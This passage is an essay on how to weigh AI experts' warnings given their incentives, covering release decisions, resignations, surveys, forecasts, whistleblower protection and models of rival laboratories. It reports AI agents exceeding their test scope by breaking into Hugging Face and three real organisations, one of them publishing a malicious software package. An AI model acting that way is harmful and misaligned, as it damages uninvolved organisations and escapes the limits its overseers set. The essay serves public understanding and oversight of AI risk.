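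People often cite GPT-2 as a case of crying wolf, and OpenAI's warning is easier to test than the warnings about Y2K. We can't observe what would have happened on 1 January 2000 without the repairs, but the full GPT-2 has been free to download since November 2019 and no disaster followed. The model was evidently not very dangerous. However, OpenAI had warned of misuse rather than catastrophe, and people did use later and better models for spam and propaganda. Delaying the full release also did little harm, since the delay lasted nine months and two recent graduates had built and released a similar model by August.

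The 2026 dispute over Claude Mythos involved a far more capable system. In April Anthropic gave selected organisations a preview of the model instead of releasing it generally, because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. In May the psychologist Gary Marcus responded to the wider alarm with an essay called "Misplaced panic over AI progress". Scepticism was reasonable, since such warnings can also serve as advertising, but a security flaw is easier to check than a forecast about propaganda. A software maker can test whether a reported flaw exists and repair it, so early access could do some good whether or not the panic was justified.

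Two disclosures that summer made it harder to dismiss the warnings about AI and hacking. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency, one of the models was Mythos 5, a later model than the preview, and it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

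These incidents show that AI systems can break into real organisations without anyone intending it. We don't know whether a general release of the Mythos preview would have been a disaster, since nobody tried it and criminals might have found the model less useful than Anthropic feared. The incidents also fit Hanson's expectation that small, visible failures will come before large ones and give people something concrete to work on. But both companies' models caused the damage during testing, before any customer was involved. Holding back a release doesn't prevent that kind of accident, so the people who design the tests need to have safeguards in place before the model is ready.

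## How can expert advice be separated from the expert's incentives?

An expert's advice can be right even if the expert had a motive to give it. A researcher whose colleagues laugh at alarm may say "wait" to avoid ridicule, because waiting is right, or for both reasons. The motive still matters because it makes the researcher more likely to say "wait" even when waiting is a mistake, so listeners learn less from hearing it.

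Motives matter less when an expert offers reasons that other people can check. Hanson's data on locomotives would be just as good if an AI company had published them. But experts can leave out inconvenient evidence, and most funders and politicians can't check a technical argument themselves, so they have to take part of the advice on trust.

### How much should a motive change a listener's mind?

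In this illustrative example, a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that early safety work is necessary and asks an expert whether to start now. A candid but fallible expert says "wait" 30% of the time when the work is necessary and 90% of the time when it isn't. For an expert protecting a reputation among colleagues who dislike alarm, those figures are 70% and 98%.

In 1,000 such cases, the work is necessary in 200. The candid expert says "wait" in 60 of those 200 and in 720 of the other 800. So when this expert says "wait", the chance that the work is necessary is 60 in 780, or 7.7%. The table shows the same calculation for each answer, and also for an expert whose income comes from grants for urgent work and who says "start now" 95% of the time when the work is necessary and 60% of the time when it isn't.

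| Expert | Chance that early work is necessary, after "wait" | The same, after "start now" |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 7.7% | 63.6% |
| Guards a reputation | 15.2% | 78.9% |
| Earns grants by alarm | 3.0% | 28.4% |

After the expert says "wait", learning that the expert is guarding a reputation roughly doubles the funder's probability that the work is necessary, to 15.2%, which is still below the 20% the funder started with. An expert who said "wait" every time would leave the probability at 20%. The expert's motive is a reason to give the reassurance less weight. The reassurance would be a sign of danger only if the expert said "wait" more often when the work was necessary than when it wasn't.

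The same motive makes a warning more informative, because the expert gives one only on stronger evidence. But when the work is necessary, this expert warns the funder only 30% of the time, compared with 70% for the candid one. If the expert earns grants by raising alarm, the funder should give more weight to "wait" than to "start now", which raises the probability that the work is necessary only from 20% to 28%.

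Nobody has measured how often real experts give each answer, so the example shows which way to adjust but not by how much. A funder can also easily find a motive for any expert it disagrees with, since researchers who say "wait" have colleagues to please and those who say "start now" may have donors to please. The funder can guard against this by writing down, before asking, how much weight it would give to each answer.

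### When does a warning cost the speaker something?

A statement against interest is a claim that harms the speaker's finances, standing or position. People have little reason to make such a claim unless they believe it, so making one is good evidence of sincerity.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said he did so to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He also said Google had acted responsibly, which makes it hard to explain his warning as a grudge. He told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. But he was 75 and had said it was time to retire, so he gave up much less by leaving than a younger colleague would have.

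Jacob Coxon had more of his career ahead of him. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first large stage of training a model. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), he resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reported his warning that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. NDTV reported that he left before he had earned the right to keep his equity.

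One objection is that leaving can also bring fame. Coxon's thread went viral, and a researcher known for a brave resignation may get invitations, a book contract or a job at a safety organisation. Suppose that 2% of researchers who think the danger is serious would resign with a public warning, but only 0.1% of those who don't. A listener who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a researcher believed the danger was serious should raise that to 95% after such a resignation. If the prospect of fame raises the shares who would resign to 3% and 1%, the listener should raise it only to 75%, so the resignation is still evidence, but considerably weaker.

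The objection applies more to Coxon than to Hinton, who had already won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and had little need of publicity. But we should judge Coxon's motive by what he could have expected when he resigned. Many people leave companies on principle without press coverage, though we hear mostly about the ones who became famous, so he was certain to lose his shares but couldn't count on getting attention.

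Even a sincere warning can be mistaken. Large AI companies employ thousands of people, and the most alarmed are the most likely to resign, so one resignation is weak evidence of what the rest believe. Agreement from people who stayed makes this somewhat less of a problem. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, publicly affirmed Coxon's concern and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. But these people also chose to speak, and a company may gain from some warnings by its staff.

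Palisade Research, a nonprofit, recorded interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and has published 12 of them. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that the makers admit their sample is unrepresentative. They approached people they knew, people with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety teams are overrepresented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda said he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the danger. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, he put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high".

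Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50% without giving a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't slow down together. The estimates rest on different assumptions, so we can't compare them exactly, but sincere insiders clearly disagree widely. Most of them are also talking about how fast and how carefully companies build AI. Their warnings support starting safety work early, but they don't show which work should come first.

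### What do researchers say when nobody will name them?

A survey that doesn't name respondents in its results removes most of their fear of public embarrassment. Two recent surveys seem to disagree about how worried AI researchers are. The latest AI Impacts survey, which Portfolio describes, found a median estimate of 10% for human extinction or something comparably bad. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team led from University College London, found that only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. They present this as a challenge to the prominence of such risks in the media and policy.

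| | AI Impacts | O’Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the answers | December 2024 | June and July 2024 |
| Invitations | 19,874, to authors at six leading conferences and journals | 99,516, to authors of papers on a preprint website |
| Answers analysed | 1,580 | 4,260, of which 3,718 answered this question |
| Question | The probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
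| Result | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | 3.4% named existential risk |

The two results are compatible because the questions measure different things. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Many homeowners insure against fire, though few would name it as their greatest worry. When respondents can name only one worry, almost every answer will get a small share. Even malicious use, the most common answer in the UCL survey, came from only 10.6% of researchers.

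The two surveys' different categories widened the gap. AI Impacts put extinction and permanent disempowerment in one question, while the UCL team counted existential risk separately from disempowerment (1.0%), alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and unspecified fears about safety (1.6%). All of these categories together total at most 12%, since some answers fell into several. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure for existential risk "doesn't tell the full story" because more researchers worried about alignment or control.

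Prompting matters too. AI Impacts named the catastrophe, which might lead people to give it more weight than they normally do, while the UCL team left researchers to think of it themselves. Estimates can also depend on the answer format. AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses an experiment that told people the chance of death by lightning, 1 in 300,000, and asked them for extinction risks in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that only one study has found this, and that someone who meant a tiny number would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%.

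Neither question is about when to begin. The closest AI Impacts result is that 72% of respondents wanted more or much more safety research. They were split on slowing AI development, with 34% most optimistic about the next five years if AI advanced more slowly, 34% if it advanced faster and 29% if it kept its current pace. Many researchers evidently want more safety work without wanting AI to slow down, but people who heard only about researchers' fear of extinction might assume otherwise.

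Keeping names out of a survey doesn't affect who chooses to answer it. About 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and 51% of those who answered an extinction question put the risk at 10% or more. At the extreme, if everyone who ignored the invitation would have given a lower number, the true share would be about 4%. The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but it analysed answers from only about 4% of those it invited. It expects that participants were not perfectly representative.

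AI Impacts has tried to find out how much its survey results are biased by who chooses to respond. In 2023 it told researchers only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", and it paid respondents so that people without strong views on risk had a reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few quit over the questions about extinction. People who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5%. These checks make an extreme bias unlikely, but only 15% of the researchers contacted that year replied. Some sceptics also decline on purpose. In 2024, 12 people used a link to explain why they had declined, and two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

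Asking experts in private also can't remove the influence that years in a job have had on their sincere opinions. In the UCL survey, about 2% of researchers at universities and research organisations named environmental harm as a worry, while the share in companies rounded to zero. Company researchers were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI. They may know the technology better, or they may have adopted their employers' view of it.

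### Does keeping score make experts more honest?

Scoring a forecast gives the expert a reason to be accurate. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who believes a danger is 10% likely can expect a score of 0.09 by forecasting 10%, 0.10 by forecasting 0% and 0.13 by forecasting 30%. Understating the danger as 0% therefore worsens the expected score by only 0.01. An expert whose colleagues strongly prefer reassuring forecasts might accept that, so scores work best when someone publishes them or pays for accuracy.

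The Forecasting Research Institute ran a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier contests, debated threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster about 0.4%. Nobody can score those answers until the end of the century. The organisers partly addressed this by rewarding people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say, which encourages care but also gives participants a reason to keep their forecasts close to the group's.

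Short-term questions have revealed more. The median expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its standing panel was still substantially underestimating progress. A funder can allow for a consistent error like this without knowing whether it comes from caution, habit or fear of looking foolish.

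But forecasters who underestimate progress on tests don't necessarily underestimate danger. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median answer of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. In 2022, superforecasters had been much less worried than experts about extinction, but they were slightly more worried about this smaller disaster. The panel's members and the question were different, but the result is a reason not to sort forecasters into optimists and pessimists.

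The AI Futures Project grades its own predictions. In August, it estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that rate, something the scenario placed two years after its starting point would take between two years and three months and two years and ten months. Stating the slippage as a number makes it harder to excuse the forecast vaguely as "just off on timing". It was also against the forecasters' interests to admit that their best-known work had been too fast. Still, they chose how to measure progress and did the grading themselves, and a grader with no stake in the result would be more convincing.

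Scoring experts' forecasts also cannot show whether safety work would help. An expert may predict every benchmark result correctly and still be wrong about whether founding a research field today would make AI safer.

### Can people agree in advance when to act?

Hanson proposed tracking AI's progress on a list of hard problems, with experts judging how close AI was to solving each one. This would let people wait to start AI safety work without relying on anyone to have the courage to say when to begin. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that it might already be time to set up the tracking system, though not to start the safety work.

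Hanson also suggested tracking how automated jobs are. A US government database divides work into about 800 kinds of job, and people had rated the automation of each from one to five at various times over twenty years. Hanson found that 25 mostly mundane variables predicted half the variation in these ratings, and that the pattern had barely changed over that period. A change in the pattern might show that AI had begun to affect the economy in a new way. He granted that this method would track everyday effects, not extreme ones, so it would be a poor guide to catastrophe.

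People need less courage to act on a signal they agreed on beforehand, as with the evacuation rules Grace described. Those who want to wait also have a harder time finding a new reason each time AI passes a test. But the signal can come too late. If it comes five years before human-level AI and the field takes ten years to build, the field will be ready five years late even if everyone follows the rule.

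Someone also has to enforce the agreement. In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that might be catastrophically dangerous. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) presents the change as part of a wider loosening of safeguards as companies compete. Those conditions were about slowing AI development, but a trigger for safety work would face the same difficulty. It is easy to promise to act later, and the people who made the promise may be free to rewrite it when it becomes hard to keep. A funder would find it harder to back out if it had already put the money under an independent trustee, to be spent when the signal came.

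### What would protect employees who warn?

Employees often see dangerous test results before anyone else, and their employer can punish them for speaking out. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff had risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, had refused to sign, though the equity was most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report.

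California's 2025 law on frontier AI forbids developers from retaliating against employees responsible for safety who report certain dangers to the authorities or to their managers. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The law protects people who have good reason to believe there is a specific and substantial danger. This kind of protection does little for a researcher who tells a newspaper that his whole field should have started safety work ten years ago, because that is an opinion about priorities.

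Protecting experts makes it less risky for them to give a warning, so each warning is weaker evidence that they are sincere. The earlier example suggests that protection is usually still worthwhile. If it made the expert who guards a reputation as open as the candid one, the probability that early work is necessary would rise to 64% after a warning, instead of 79%. But the funder would hear a warning in 70% of the cases where the work was necessary, up from 30%.

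Laws against retaliation can't make colleagues friendlier or make another company hire someone with a reputation for causing trouble. They also don't help academics, whose careers depend on reviewers and hiring committees. They may encourage some unfounded complaints, so whoever receives the reports needs the skill and access to check them.

### Would rival laboratories believe each other's warnings?

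A laboratory has an obvious motive to warn its competitors of a danger, because they may slow down while it keeps going. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (ICML 2026) analyses this problem for two competing laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each must decide whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

In the model, laboratories fall into what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Each laboratory fears losing its place in the race, so it sets its risk threshold for acting too high for a warning to reach in practice. Even compelling evidence then fails to bring about joint safety work. Reputation can raise an individual expert's threshold in a similar way, but competition raises the laboratories' thresholds, so making warnings anonymous would not help.

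The paper also finds that a laboratory can damage trust by disclosing results selectively to make a warning look more severe. Suppose a laboratory runs ten safety tests, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm. Even if the system is safe, there is a 65% chance that at least one test will look alarming. A rival that sees only the alarming result can't tell whether it was the only test or the worst of ten, and will sensibly discount it. If both laboratories had agreed to publish all ten results, the rival would have the information needed to judge the alarm.

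In other models, better evidence may not be enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a "warning shot", a limited disaster that convinces everyone of the danger. In a race where the winner takes nearly everything, such a disaster changes little unless it also leads governments to change what the racers stand to gain or lose, for instance by making them liable for harm.

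In *Import AI 468* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises a model in which the outcome depends on how far rival firms trust each other. They always race until disaster when trust is low and almost always stop when it is high. In between, either can happen, and more transparency can at first make things worse. If a firm can quickly see whether its rival has stopped, it loses less by waiting for the rival to go first, so both may wait. All these results come from mathematics, not from observing real companies, and they depend on what each model assumes about the prize for winning.

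The ICML paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence for itself. Outside investigators could do some of that checking. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the incident, so competitors did not have to rely on OpenAI's word alone. But OpenAI invited them, and a company that decides when to invite investigators can still choose which of its warnings others can check.
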